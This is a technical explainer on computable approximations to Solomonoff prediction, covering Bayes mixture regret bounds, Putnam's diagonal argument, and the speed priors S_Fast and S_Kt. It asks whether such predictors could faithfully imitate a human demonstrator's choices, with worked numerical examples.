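# Computable approximations to Solomonoff prediction, and whether they could imitate people

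## What does Solomonoff prediction promise an imitator of human behavior?

Solomonoff prediction, or Solomonoff induction, is a mathematical method for predicting how a sequence will continue. Ray Solomonoff published it in 1964, and Leonid Levin gave it a rigorous form around 1970. The method considers every explanation of the data that a computer program can express, and gives explanations with longer programs smaller starting weights. It averages their predictions by weight and shifts weight toward the explanations that have predicted well. If a computable process generates the data, the total prediction error stays below a fixed number, however long the sequence runs. No computer can carry out the method exactly, so researchers have developed various computable substitutes.

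Such a predictor could be used to imitate a person. The person's actions form a sequence, and a program given the probability of each possible next action can choose its own actions with the same probabilities. How useful the error bound is for imitation depends on which quantity it bounds.

### Sequence prediction and the Bayes mixture

A predictor takes the symbols so far and assigns a probability to each possible next symbol. The symbols may be bits, letters or the actions available to a person. The usual score is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the symbol that occurred. With base-2 logarithms the loss is measured in bits, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit, 1/8 gives three bits, and 1 gives zero. Multiplying the probabilities from each step gives the probability of the whole string x, so the total loss on x is −log₂ of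 the probability that the predictor gives to x.

Regret is a predictor's total loss minus the total loss of some other predictor, usually the best one available for comparison. Coding theorists call the same quantity redundancy.

A Bayes mixture is a predictor that averages many models. Write ν for a model, and w(ν) for its prior weight, the share of belief that the model holds before any data arrive. The weights are positive and add up to at most 1. The set of models is the model class, and the mixture ξ gives a string x the probability

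ξ(x) = Σ w(ν)·ν(x), summed over all ν in the model class.

After a sequence x, the mixture ξ gives the next symbol a the probability ξ(xa)/ξ(x). Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, a philosopher's survey of the subject, notes that one can compute the same prediction step by step. After each symbol, one multiplies every model's weight by the probability the model gave that symbol, rescales the weights to sum to 1, and uses them to average the models' next predictions. Suppose there are two models of a coin, one fair and one that always lands heads, with weight 1/2 each. After three heads, their weights are 1/9 and 8/9, and the mixture gives a fourth head the probability 17/18. A single tail would permanently reduce the second model's weight to 0.

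### The bound

The central guarantee takes three lines. Let μ be any model in the class.

1. ξ(x) is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of them is w(μ)·μ(x). So ξ(x) ≥ w(μ)·μ(x).
2. Taking −log₂ of both sides gives −log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + log₂(1/w(μ)).
3. The left side is the mixture's total loss and −log₂ μ(x) is the total loss of μ, so the regret is at most log₂(1/w(μ)) bits.

The inequality in the first line is called dominance. The resulting bound does not depend on the length of x. If μ has prior weight 1/1024, the mixture's total loss on any sequence is at most 10 bits more than μ's. Over a million symbols, that is at most a hundred-thousandth of a bit per symbol.

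The regret bound holds on every sequence and against every model in the class, wherever the data came from. Showing that the mixture's probabilities are close to the true ones requires a further assumption, called realizability, that the true source of the data is in the model class. Let μ be that source. The regret against μ, averaged over the sequences μ generates, is the KL divergence from μ to ξ, which is the expected extra log loss from predicting with ξ instead of μ. Because the regret never exceeds log₂(1/w(μ)), neither does this divergence.

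Two facts set out in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) turn this into a statement about probabilities. First, by the chain rule, the KL divergence over a whole sequence equals the sum, over all steps, of the expected KL divergence between the true and predicted next-symbol distributions. Second, the squared error at each step is at most ln 2 times the KL divergence at that step in bits. Squared error here is the squared difference between the true and predicted probability, summed over all possible symbols. The sum of expected squared errors over all time is therefore at most ln 2 · log₂(1/w(μ)) = ln(1/w(μ)), which is about 6.93 when w(μ) = 1/1024.

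A sum over infinitely many steps can be finite only if its terms approach zero, so the predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability one. *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction* credits this result to Solomonoff's 1978 work and notes that the proof requires only dominance. In the example, the expected number of steps with a squared error above 0.1 is at most 69, but the bound does not determine when those steps occur. The errors usually do not shrink steadily, and a mixture may predict well for a long time and then badly when two models that had agreed start to differ in their predictions.

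*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) shows that if the source is deterministic, the probabilities that the mixture ξ puts on wrong symbols add up to at most ln(1/w(μ)) over all steps. For a random source, the KL bound gives the same limit on the expected total probability that ξ puts on symbols the source would never produce.

### Solomonoff's choice of models and weights

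The usefulness of the bound depends on the class and the weights. A small class may leave out the true source. In a large class, most sources must have small weights because the weights sum to 1, and each halving of w(μ) adds one bit to the regret bound.

Solomonoff prediction uses a universal machine, a computer that can run any program, and has it read its program from a tape of fair coin flips. The Solomonoff prior M(x) is the probability that the machine's output begins with x. A particular 10-bit program has a 1/1024 chance of appearing on the tape, and a particular 20-bit program has a chance of about one in a million, so strings with short programs get high probability. For example, a short loop can print a thousand nines, but a typical string of a thousand random digits has no program much shorter than the string itself.

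M is a semimeasure, which is like a probability distribution except that the probabilities of x0 and x1 may add up to less than the probability of x. M(x0) and M(x1) add up to less than M(x) because some programs print x and then run forever without printing anything more. Those programs count toward M(x) but toward neither M(x0) nor M(x1).

Up to a constant factor, M is also a Bayes mixture over every semimeasure that a program can approximate from below, which includes every computable probability distribution. Each model ν has weight 2 to the power −K(ν), where K(ν), its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. With this weight, the bound gives a regret of about K(μ) bits. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that a machine made for one sequence can beat M on it, as a machine that prints only zeros does on a string of zeros, but the machine's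 complexity limits its advantage.

The difficulty for an imitator is the size of K(μ). A source that a ten-bit program can describe has a prior weight of 1/1024. Nobody knows how long the shortest program for a person's choice probabilities is, but if it took ten million bits, the guarantee would allow ten million bits of regret. K(μ) also depends on the choice of universal machine. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that for any string, however complex, some universal machine gives it a complexity of 1. They ask for a "natural" machine without such built-in biases, but admit that "natural" has no rigorous definition. Sterkenburg reports that many see this dependence as a main challenge to the theory.

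M can only be approximated from below. Lang describes the procedure in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*: run all programs in parallel, and whenever one prints a string that begins with x, add that program's probability to a running total. The total rises toward M(x), but nobody can tell how far it still has to go, because a program that has printed nothing for a year may still print such a string. Predictions are harder to approximate than M itself, because each is a ratio of two such totals, and further computation can raise or lower the ratio. Stopping the computation by a fixed rule gives a computable predictor, but no computable predictor is universal.

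### From predicting a person to acting in their place

The terms for the human case come from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). The demonstrator is the person, or other source of actions, to be imitated. The imitator is the program that tries to choose actions with the demonstrator's probabilities. At each step one of them acts and the environment returns an observation. A policy assigns probabilities to actions given everything that has happened so far, and the imitator's model class consists of candidate policies. The imitator doesn't need to predict the environment, because it takes the observations as given. The bound applies to the demonstrator's actions, and w is the prior weight of the demonstrator's true policy.

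Realizability now means that the class contains the person's policy. For the full Solomonoff mixture, this assumes that a program could compute the person's action probabilities. For any smaller class, the assumption is much stronger, and Cohen and colleagues, who rely on it, acknowledge that it will fail in many settings.

The argument for predicting the whole distribution of actions, rather than just the most likely next one, is about safety. Whoever runs an imitator probably wants events to unfold much as they would have with the demonstrator in charge. People keep most devastating events rare. If an imitator could keep rare whatever the demonstrator kept rare, it would avoid such events without anyone having to list them in advance or quantify how bad each one is. Predicting only the most likely action would not be enough for this. For example, if a supervisor sends back one report in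 five for a second check, a program that always took the supervisor's more likely action would send back none.

The bound on prediction error does not by itself stop an imitator from taking actions the person would never take. It averages error over histories that the person produces. KL divergence in this direction also penalizes the predictor heavily for giving too little probability to what the person does, but only lightly for giving some to what the person never does. With w = 1/1024, the bound allows the probability that the mixture gives to actions the person would never take to add up to as much as 6.93 over all steps. An imitator that drew its own action alongside the person at every step could thus draw about seven such actions on average, and even one might be enough for the imitation to fail.

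Once the imitator acts, its own actions affect which situations it faces. A small mistake can lead to a state the person would never have reached, where the mixture's accuracy on the person's data is little guide to how well it will predict. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2010 result by Ross and Bagnell on how fast such errors can accumulate. If a classifier errs at a rate ε per action in the demonstrator's situations, an imitator that uses it for T steps can make up to T²ε mistakes on average, because each step carries a small chance of a first mistake, after which every remaining step may go wrong. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a hundred steps, this bound is 10 mistakes, compared with an average of 0.1 in the demonstrator's situations. Formal work before that of Cohen and colleagues dealt with this problem in environments that restart, such as a driving program that gets a new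 car after every crash, but a sales representative writing to a client has no such restart.

After it takes over, an imitator that samples each action from the mixture might count its own actions as further data about the person. Drawing a sequence from a mixture is the same as drawing one model according to the weights and letting it generate everything, so this imitator behaves exactly as if it had picked one policy at random at the handover and followed it from then on. If the true policy holds 99% of the weight by then, there is a 1% chance that the imitator follows a different one for good. If the imitator freezes its weights instead, it in effect draws a new policy at every step, and over a hundred steps the chance of drawing a wrong policy at least once is 63%. Wrong policies may agree with the person almost everywhere, but there is no evidence that they do in situations the person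 never entered. The imitator designed by Cohen and colleagues updates only on actions that the demonstrator chose, and it hands some steps back to the demonstrator to get them.

### Three ways to make the mixture computable

All of this assumes a mixture that a computer can evaluate. One way to get one is to restrict the model class, for instance to models that predict from only the last few symbols. The bound requires only dominance, so it still holds for every model that remains. *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* recommends a well-chosen class to reduce computation. But the restriction sacrifices realizability, since a person whose choices depend on something said an hour ago is not in a class of models with such short memory.

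Another way is to keep all programs but give each one less weight the longer it takes to print its output. The slowest programs then have so little total weight that the computer can leave them out. The bound is worse for sources that are simple to describe but slow to run.

The remaining way is to train a neural network to copy the mixture's predictions. Each training sequence comes from a model drawn at random according to the prior weights, and the network is trained to minimize log loss on these sequences. Li and Teng show that the mixture itself achieves the lowest possible average loss, and that a network with a higher average loss can do much worse on rare sources. If the network's total log loss per sequence is on average 0.01 bits above the minimum, their bound on the squared-error sum for a source of weight 1/1024 is about 22, compared with 6.93 for the exact mixture.

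## Why can no computable predictor be universal?

All three ways of making the mixture computable give up part of Solomonoff's guarantee. Any computable method must, because for every computable predictor there is a computable sequence that it never learns to predict. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the argument for this in 1963 as a criticism of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction.

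### The diagonal argument

Take any computable predictor p for sequences of 0s and 1s. The following program uses p to generate a sequence:

1. Run p on the empty string and print the symbol with the lower probability. If the probabilities are equal, print 0.
2. Run p on the output so far and print the next symbol by the same rule.
3. Repeat step 2 forever.

The program consists of p and a few extra lines, so the sequence is computable. Logicians call this kind of construction diagonalization. Since p gives each symbol in the sequence a probability of at most 1/2, it loses at least one bit per symbol. A model that runs the same program predicts the sequence with no loss. The regret of p against this model therefore grows without bound, while a Bayes mixture that included the model would have a fixed limit on its regret. If a predictor has to name a single symbol at each step, the program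 can print the other one, and the predictor is wrong every time.

For example, let p estimate the probability of a 1 as (number of 1s so far + 1) / (number of symbols so far + 2). The estimate starts at 1/2, so the program prints 0. It then falls to 1/3, so the program prints 1, which brings the estimate back to 1/2. The result is 010101…, which is easy to continue, but p never gives the correct next symbol a probability above 1/2.

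Adding a model of the alternating sequence to p would fix this failure, but the new predictor would have its own diagonal sequence. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) quotes Putnam's conclusion that there is no cleverest learning machine. For any machine, one can build another that learns everything the first one learns and something more.

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses the same construction to prove that M is not computable. If M were computable, its diagonal sequence would have a computable model with some positive weight w. By dominance, M would give every beginning of the sequence a probability of at least w. But by construction, M would give the first t symbols a probability of at most 2 to the power −t. If w is 1/1024, M would have to give the first eleven symbols a probability of at least 1/1024 and at most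 1/2048, which is impossible.

The argument also works for classes narrower than the computable sequences. Printing the less likely symbol takes hardly any more time or memory than running the predictor, so if a predictor runs within some limit, its diagonal sequence can be computed within roughly the same limit. In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) conclude that a predictor that succeeds on every sequence in such a class must lie outside the class. They apply this to polynomial time, where the running time is at most some fixed power of the length of the data.

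Belot also shows that a predictor fails on far more sequences than it succeeds on. Suppose a predictor names one symbol at each step and succeeds if it eventually stops making errors. After its last error, its own predictions determine the rest of the sequence, so each success corresponds to a finite string. There are only countably many finite strings but uncountably many infinite sequences. We can infer little about people from this count, because nobody has reason to think that human behavior is a typical infinite sequence. The diagonal sequence is also an unlikely model of a person, since its source has to run the predictor at every step. Still, the diagonal argument establishes that a computable imitator needs a stronger assumption about the person it imitates than that a program could compute their action probabilities.

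### How far M is from computable

A mixture over all computable probability distributions would satisfy the regret bound for each of them, but it is not computable either. One obstacle, as Sterkenburg explains, is that no program can list exactly these distributions. A program can list the wider class that Levin used instead, the semimeasures approximable from below. M belongs to this class and dominates every member of it. The diagonal argument does not rule this out, because the diagonal program would have to determine which of two symbols has the lower probability, and it cannot do that using only approximations from below.

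Widening the class further doesn't help. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) compares seven classes of distributions and semimeasures. The weakest form of computability it considers is limit computability. A quantity is limit computable if some program produces an endless series of guesses that converges to it. The semimeasures approximable from below are the largest of the seven classes that anything limit computable can dominate.

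Leike and Hutter place four variants of M in the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by how far they exceed what an ordinary computer can solve. The higher levels require a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any program will ever stop. Normalizing M means rescaling it so the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to 1. The last two variants leave out programs that print only finitely many symbols. The symbols in brackets are the standard names of the levels.

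| Variant | Probability of a string | Prediction of the next symbol |
|---|---|---|
| M | approximable from below (Σ₁) | limit computable (Δ₂) |
| M, normalized | limit computable (Δ₂) | limit computable (Δ₂) |
| M without programs that stop printing | approximable from above with a halting oracle (Π₂) | limit computable with a halting oracle (Δ₃) |
| The same, normalized | limit computable with a halting oracle (Δ₃) | limit computable with a halting oracle (Δ₃) |

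Leike and Hutter prove that none of these placements can be improved, although for the last two variants the proof covers only certain universal machines. Those variants are harder because they require knowing which programs will keep printing forever. Normalized M predicts at least as well as M because it gives every string at least as much probability.

Limit computability doesn't help much when someone needs a prediction today. Hutter points out that it doesn't even provide the lower bounds that approximation from below does. Suppose the latest guess gives a probability of 0.3 that a manager will approve a request. That guess may already be accurate, or it may later move to 0.9, and the computation provides no margin of error.

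### Powerful computable predictors are complex

Legg (2006) proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that no short, elegant predictor can achieve even the more modest aim of learning every simple sequence. In his definition, a predictor names one symbol at each step and learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many errors. Complexity again means the length of the shortest program.

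Legg first shows that for every n, some computable predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to n, and that its own complexity need not be much greater than n. The predictor stores h, the number of programs of at most n bits that print forever. At each step, it runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have printed one more symbol than the data contain. This wait always ends, because h of the programs never stop printing. The predictor then predicts the next symbol from the first program whose output matches the data. For n = 100, storing h takes about 114 bits. But no algorithm can compute h for every n, so the proof shows that these predictors exist without giving a general way to build them.

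He then shows that a predictor that learns all sequences of complexity up to n must have complexity of at least n, give or take a constant. This follows from the diagonal argument, because the program that generates a predictor's diagonal sequence is the predictor plus a few lines. A simple predictor therefore has a simple diagonal sequence, which it fails to learn. A simple predictor can still learn some very complex sequences. One that always predicts 0 will learn a million random digits followed by endless 0s, since it makes no errors after the millionth digit.

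In any consistent formal system, once n is large enough, it is impossible to prove that a particular predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to n. If such a proof existed, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one, then print the predictor it describes. The predictor would then have a short description, which contradicts the previous theorem. Legg estimates that the limit on what can be proved is around n = 1000 for reasonable systems, and concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

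These theorems matter less for imitation than they may seem to, because the troublesome sequences are extremely slow to compute. Legg also describes a short predictor that learns every sequence for which some program prints the first n symbols in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all large n. After seeing n symbols, it runs every program of at most n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and predicts the next symbol using the first one whose output matches the data. If a program can reproduce a person's behavior, it presumably runs far faster than this condition requires. But after only 100 symbols, the predictor would need about 6×10⁶⁰ steps to make its next prediction.

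### The cost of running every short program

The obvious substitute for M, a mixture of all programs of up to l bits, each run for t steps, has the same problem. There are 2ˡ⁺¹ − 1 such programs, so a prediction takes about 2ˡ⁺¹·t steps. If l is 100 bits, the length of about twelve characters of plain text, there are 2.5×10³⁰ programs, and a computer performing 10¹⁸ steps per second would need about 80,000 years to run each of them for a single step. Every additional bit doubles the time.

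A mixture of this kind also fails on random behavior if its programs print symbols rather than probabilities. Programs of up to 100 bits can print at most about 2¹⁰¹ different strings of any given length. If a person makes 200 choices as random as coin flips, there are 2²⁰⁰ equally likely results, and the chance that any program matches the actual one is less than one in 10²⁹. When no program matches, the mixture assigns the data probability zero and cannot make further predictions. The programs have to output probabilities to avoid this, but there are just as many of them to run.

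Vovk's *Prediction of Stochastic Sequences* (1989) studied how to estimate the probability of the next bit when the source is simple enough. As Filan and colleagues describe it, his approach sets two limits in advance, both functions of the data length n. The first limits the time for computing the source's probability for a string of length n, and the second limits how many bits of the source's description that computation may read. If the time limit is polynomial and the description limit is logarithmic in n, a single polynomial-time predictor can predict all sources within these limits.

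Trying every description is feasible because the length limit grows only logarithmically with the data. If the limit is 2·log₂ n bits, there are only about n² possible descriptions of that length. For 1,000 symbols, that is about a million descriptions of 20 bits each, which a computer can easily try. But the same limit allows only about 40 bits after a million symbols, and it would not reach ten million bits until the data had 2 to the power 5,000,000 symbols. If a description of a person's choices needs even a few thousand bits, the person is outside the class for any practical amount of data. The time limit also restricts the class. Filan and colleagues note that a predictor designed for one polynomial time limit fails on sources that need certain larger ones, so its builder has to guess in advance how much computation the source uses. Whether a cleverer method could avoid trying every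 description depends partly on questions in cryptography.

### Do different approximations converge?

Computable approximations also weaken a standard defense of Solomonoff prediction. Critics say that the choice of universal machine is arbitrary, and defenders reply that any two Solomonoff priors dominate each other up to a constant factor, so their predictions converge as data accumulate. Critics also say that M is not computable, and defenders reply that computable approximations exist. The philosophical objection is that defenders who rely on these approximations can't also use the convergence reply, because the approximations need not converge to each other.

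Two computable predictors can disagree forever on the same data. Let p be a computable approximation of M that is a true probability distribution, and let D be its diagonal sequence. Let q be an equal mixture of p and the model that predicts D with certainty. Both p and q are computable. If the data follow D, then after ten symbols q always gives the next one a probability above 0.999, while p never goes above 1/2. Two people who use different universal machines, or different rules for stopping the same computation, could get approximations that disagree in this way.

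The best reply uses the two guarantees of every Bayes mixture, convergence and the regret bound. Two computable mixtures that both contain the true source converge to its probabilities and therefore to each other. They can disagree permanently only if at least one omits the source or the data fall in a set of sequences that has probability zero under the source. Even Solomonoff predictors, the incomputable ideal, need such a condition. Sterkenburg notes that for any two of them, there are sequences on which they never come to agree.

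The regret bound means that nobody has to choose between p and q. A half-and-half mixture of two approximations loses at most one bit more than the better of them on any sequence, and an equal mixture of 1,024 loses at most ten bits more than the best. The mixture still isn't universal, because it is computable and so has its own diagonal sequence. The objection therefore refutes the claim that a computable approximation is an objective starting point for all prediction. It matters much less for imitating a particular person, because a mixture can include many approximations with only a few bits of extra loss. But if none of them predicts the person well, the mixture isn't guaranteed to either.

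## What do speed priors guarantee, and how long do they take to compute?

A speed prior makes the mixture computable by giving slower programs less weight, so that a computer can leave out the slowest ones with a known limit on the resulting error. Researchers have analyzed two such priors in detail. One has a good guarantee for predicting random sources but takes an impractically long time to compute. The other is faster, but nobody has proved a useful guarantee of this kind for it.

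### Kt cost and the FAST algorithm

Both priors start from Levin's measure of difficulty, Kt. If a program of ℓ bits takes t steps to print a string x, its score is ℓ + log₂ t, and Kt(x) is the lowest score of any program that prints x. Doubling the running time therefore raises the score by one, the same as adding one bit to the program. A 20-bit program that takes 1,024 steps has a score of 30, as does a 25-bit program that takes 32 steps. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) contrasts Kt with measures that fix a time limit in advance and count only program length.

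The FAST algorithm runs all programs in order of their Kt value. In phase i, it runs each program of ℓ ≤ i bits for up to 2^(i−ℓ) steps. In phase 3, for example, one-bit programs get four steps, two-bit programs get two and three-bit programs get one. A program that prints x does so in phase i exactly when its Kt value is at most i, so the two programs above both first succeed in phase 30. Every phase starts from scratch, but this wastes little time because each phase takes about twice as long as the one before.

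FAST produces any string as quickly as the fastest program for it, up to a constant factor. According to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2000 report *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, the factor is at most 2ᴷ⁺¹, where K is the complexity of the fast program. If K is 50 bits, this bound is about 2×10¹⁵.

### The two priors

In the same report, Schmidhuber proposed that all strings that no method can compute within t steps should together have a prior probability inversely proportional to t. He turned this into a prior by giving phase i of FAST a weight of 2^(−i), and Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, presented it as a computable replacement for M. Filan and colleagues call it S_Fast and compare it with their own variant, S_Kt. Up to a constant factor for S_Fast, the definitions are

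S_Fast(x) = Σ 2^(−2ℓ)/t and S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ)/t, summed over all programs that print x.

S_Fast differs from S_Kt only in counting the length of a program twice. A ten-bit program that takes 1,024 steps adds about one millionth to S_Kt(x), but about one billionth to S_Fast(x).

The double counting comes from the way FAST divides its time, which is easiest to see in a random procedure that Schmidhuber calls GUESS. GUESS tosses a coin until it gets heads, then sets a budget of 2^i steps, where i is the number of tosses. It then runs a program, choosing each bit by coin toss and halving the remaining budget whenever the program reads another bit. S_Fast(x) is the probability that the output starts with x. To run a given program of ℓ bits for t steps, GUESS has to draw an initial budget of at least 2^ℓ·t steps, which has a probability of roughly 2^(−ℓ)/t, and toss the right ℓ bits, which has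 a probability of 2^(−ℓ).

Filan and colleagues show that S_Kt also has the two properties that justify calling it a speed prior. First, strings that no program can print within t steps have a total probability of at most 1/t. Second, if some program prints the first n symbols of a sequence in f(n) steps, the share of the prior contributed by programs whose running time grows faster than f(n) goes to zero as n grows.

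### The loss bound for S_Kt

The guarantee for S_Kt applies to sources that are estimable in polynomial time, meaning that some program can compute the probability of any string to within a fixed factor, in time at most a fixed power of the string's length. At each step, the predictor chooses the prediction with the lowest expected loss under S_Kt and incurs a loss between 0 and 1. For example, if the loss is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one, the predictor chooses the more likely symbol.

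Let L be the expected total loss, over n steps, of an informed predictor that knows the true source μ. Let D be the KL divergence from μ to S_Kt over those steps, measured with natural logarithms. Filan and colleagues prove that

excess loss ≤ 2D + 2√(L·D), where D = O(log n).

Suppose D is 20. If the informed predictor makes 1,000 errors on average, S_Kt makes at most 323 more. If the informed predictor makes none, S_Kt makes at most 40. Since L can't exceed n, the excess grows no faster than √(n·log n), so the excess per step shrinks toward zero.

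The proof shows that S_Kt gives each string nearly as much probability as the true source does:

1. Let ν be the quickly computable estimate of μ. Divide the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each string of a given length, so that the segment for x has width ν(x). Build a machine that reads its program as the digits of a binary fraction and prints each symbol once the digits read so far determine which segment the fraction is in.
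2. Every segment contains a binary interval at least a quarter as wide, so x has a program of at most log₂(1/ν(x)) + 2 bits on this machine. A string with probability 1/1024 has a program of at most 12 bits.
3. To print n symbols, the machine computes ν about 2n times and reads the program. This takes polynomial time in n and in the length of the program.
4. The universal machine can simulate this machine with a fixed amount of extra code and a polynomial slowdown. Therefore S_Kt(x) is at least a constant times μ(x), divided by a polynomial in n and log(1/μ(x)).
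5. Taking logarithms and averaging over strings from μ turns the polynomial into a term of order log n, which bounds D. A theorem of Hutter's that holds for any prior converts D into the bound on loss.

Solomonoff's M has a fixed bound on its KL divergence from the source, while the bound for S_Kt grows with the data because a program's weight under S_Kt falls as its running time grows. If a program takes n³ steps to print n symbols, its time penalty is about 30 bits after a thousand symbols and 60 bits after a million. The total squared error can therefore keep growing, but slowly enough that the average per step goes to zero. In return, S_Kt covers all polynomial time limits at once, whereas Vovk's method requires choosing a time limit in advance.

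### Why random data are a problem for S_Fast

Applied to S_Fast, the same proof gives a much weaker result. A string from a random source needs a program of about log₂(1/μ(x)) bits, and S_Fast counts those bits twice, so the proof only shows that S_Fast(x) is at least about μ(x)², divided by a polynomial. The bound on D then includes the entropy of the data, which is the average number of bits needed to describe them. For n fair coin flips, the entropy is n bits, and a bound on excess loss that grows in proportion to n is uninformative because the loss can't exceed n anyway. Filan and colleagues suspect that no bound like the one for S_Kt holds for S_Fast, though this weaker result doesn't prove that S_Fast predicts random sources badly.

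An imitator that sampled from S_Fast's predictions could make a person's less common choices too rarely. Suppose S_Fast gave each sequence of decisions by the supervisor who sends back one report in five roughly the square of its true probability. The two options at each step would then get 0.8² = 0.64 and 0.2² = 0.04, which become about 0.94 and 0.06 when rescaled to add up to 1. S_Fast would still identify the more likely decision, but an imitator that sampled from these probabilities would send back only one report in seventeen.

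The double counting adds little loss on deterministic sequences. If a fixed program of ℓ bits prints the whole sequence in polynomial time, counting its length twice adds only ℓ bits to the loss, however long the sequence is. The time penalty grows as log n, so S_Fast makes only logarithmically many errors on such sequences, as S_Kt does.

Schmidhuber designed his prior for data that a machine generates deterministically. In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber (2003) acknowledges that this is a stronger assumption than Solomonoff's, which requires only computable probabilities. On this view, even the moment when a neutron decays follows from a short and fast program that nobody has found yet. If the actual machine differs from the one used to define the prior, or is not optimally efficient, S_Fast still dominates the resulting distribution, and Hutter's loss bounds apply. But applying this argument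 to a person requires assuming that every apparently random choice is the output of a short and fast program. An imitator would also have to find that program, or something that predicts as well.

### Computing time

Filan and colleagues prove these limits for computing each prior to any fixed relative accuracy:

| | S_Fast | S_Kt |
|---|---|---|
| Any string of n bits | exponential in n | doubly exponential in n |
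| Along a deterministic polynomial-time sequence | polynomial in n | exponential in a power of n |
| Polynomial time for every string? | impossible | impossible |

The method for both priors is to run FAST for k phases and add up the contributions found. In S_Fast, the later phases can contribute at most 2^(−k) in total. Any n-bit string has a probability of at least about 2^(−2n), because some program of roughly n bits prints it. So about 2n phases are enough, ignoring smaller terms.

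Phase i takes i·2^i steps, and the first k phases take 2^(k+1)·(k−1) + 2 steps. For a 20-bit string, k is about 40, so the total is about 8.6×10¹³ steps. A computer that performs a billion steps per second would need about a day. Each additional bit of data makes the computation slightly more than four times as long.

S_Kt takes far longer to compute because it gives long programs more weight. After k phases, the programs not yet counted could still contribute as much as 2/(k+1), which falls very slowly. A 20-bit string may have a probability of only about one in a million, so FAST would have to run for about two million phases to bring that bound below the string's probability, and the number of steps would have more than 600,000 digits. The second factor of 2^(−ℓ) in S_Fast suppresses long programs. This makes S_Fast easier to compute, but it also weakens the guarantee, because random data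 have no short programs.

The polynomial time in the table is also less practical than it sounds. If a program of ℓ bits prints the sequence in f(n) steps, the computation of S_Fast can stop after few phases because that program already contributes a noticeable share of the probability. But this still takes about 2^(2ℓ)·f(n) steps, up to a logarithmic factor, and for a 50-bit program the first factor is about 10³⁰. Predicting the next bit also requires the probability of the wrong continuation. The known program for that continuation runs the correct program for n symbols and then prints the other bit, so it has to store n, which takes about 2·log₂ n bits. Because program length is doubled in the exponent, these extra bits multiply the time bound by about n⁴, which is a trillion after a thousand symbols.

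No program can compute either prior in polynomial time on every string, even approximately. If one could, it would also take only polynomial time to compute the prior's diagonal sequence, in which every bit is chosen to make the prior's prediction wrong. The prior would then err at every step, which contradicts the guarantee that it makes only logarithmically many errors on a sequence computable in polynomial time.

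A person's decisions would mostly fall in the first row of the table. Each of the supervisor's decisions carries about 0.72 bits of entropy, so a typical record of 100 decisions needs a program of about 72 bits. Computing S_Fast for this record takes about 144 phases, or 6×10⁴⁵ steps. Even at 10¹⁸ steps per second, that would take about 2×10²⁰ years.

### What the guarantee assumes about a person

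Applying the loss bound for S_Kt to a human demonstrator requires assuming that the person's choice probabilities are estimable in polynomial time. This means that a polynomial-time estimate of the probability of the whole record must stay within a fixed factor of the true value at every length. If the estimate for each step is 1% too low, the estimate for the whole record is too low by a factor of about 23,000 after a thousand steps, and the factor keeps growing. The errors therefore have to shrink quickly or cancel out. The theorem also covers a single sequence, so if the record includes what the person saw as well as what they did, the assumption covers the person's surroundings too, unless someone adapts the proof to take observations as given.

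The main reason to think that a person satisfies the assumption is that brains are physical systems. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a common belief, known as the extended Church–Turing thesis, that simple, efficient mechanisms govern natural processes. But this supports a different claim, that a computer could efficiently sample the person's behavior. Estimating the probability of that behavior can be much harder. The paper gives an example of a distribution that is easy to sample but whose probabilities are infeasible to compute under standard cryptographic assumptions.

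With a person, the difficulty is that the record leaves out things that may affect the supervisor's next decision, such as mood, memories and a conversation at lunch. To find the probability of the recorded decisions, a program has to add up the probabilities of all the hidden histories that could have led to them. If 100 yes-or-no facts described the hidden state, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ possible states. A program could track the probability of each state and update it after every decision, in time proportional to n. The source would then count as estimable in polynomial time, even though no computer could track that many states.

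The time penalty has little effect on the loss bound, because S_Kt penalizes only the logarithm of the running time. A program that takes 10³⁰ steps loses about 100 bits. If a person's choice probabilities need a description of ten million bits, that penalty is negligible, and the guarantee is nearly the same as the one for M. It still allows millions of bits of regret, which the O(log n) in the theorem doesn't show because its constants depend on the source. The polynomial-time assumption may well be a smaller problem for an imitator than the length of the description or the time needed to compute S_Kt.

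### Results since 2016

Filan and colleagues left open whether the loss bounds can be improved, and how to close the gap between "not polynomial" and their exponential and doubly exponential limits. There seems to have been little direct follow-up. A university database lists only six citations of their paper.

The closest newer result comes from Voitovych and colleagues, who study a different task, in which a learner sees a stream of items and predicts a yes-or-no label for each. For an imitator, the items could be reports and the labels the supervisor's decisions. The stream may be any process that a program can sample within a known polynomial time limit. The labels must follow a fixed rule from a class with finite VC dimension d, which is the size of the largest set of items that rules in the class can label in every possible way.

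Voitovych and colleagues construct one distribution that dominates every process within the time limit. If a process has a description of K bits, the distribution gives each sequence a probability at most about K + 2·log₂ K bits lower than the process does. Unlike the penalty for S_Kt, this one doesn't grow with the data. The learner samples from this distribution and runs in polynomial time for any fixed d, provided it can call a procedure that finds a rule in the class to fit given labels. But the bound on the learner's errors contains the term d·K²·2^K, which is above 400 million when d = 1 and K = 20. An exponential-time version of the learner replaces this term with one proportional to d·K.

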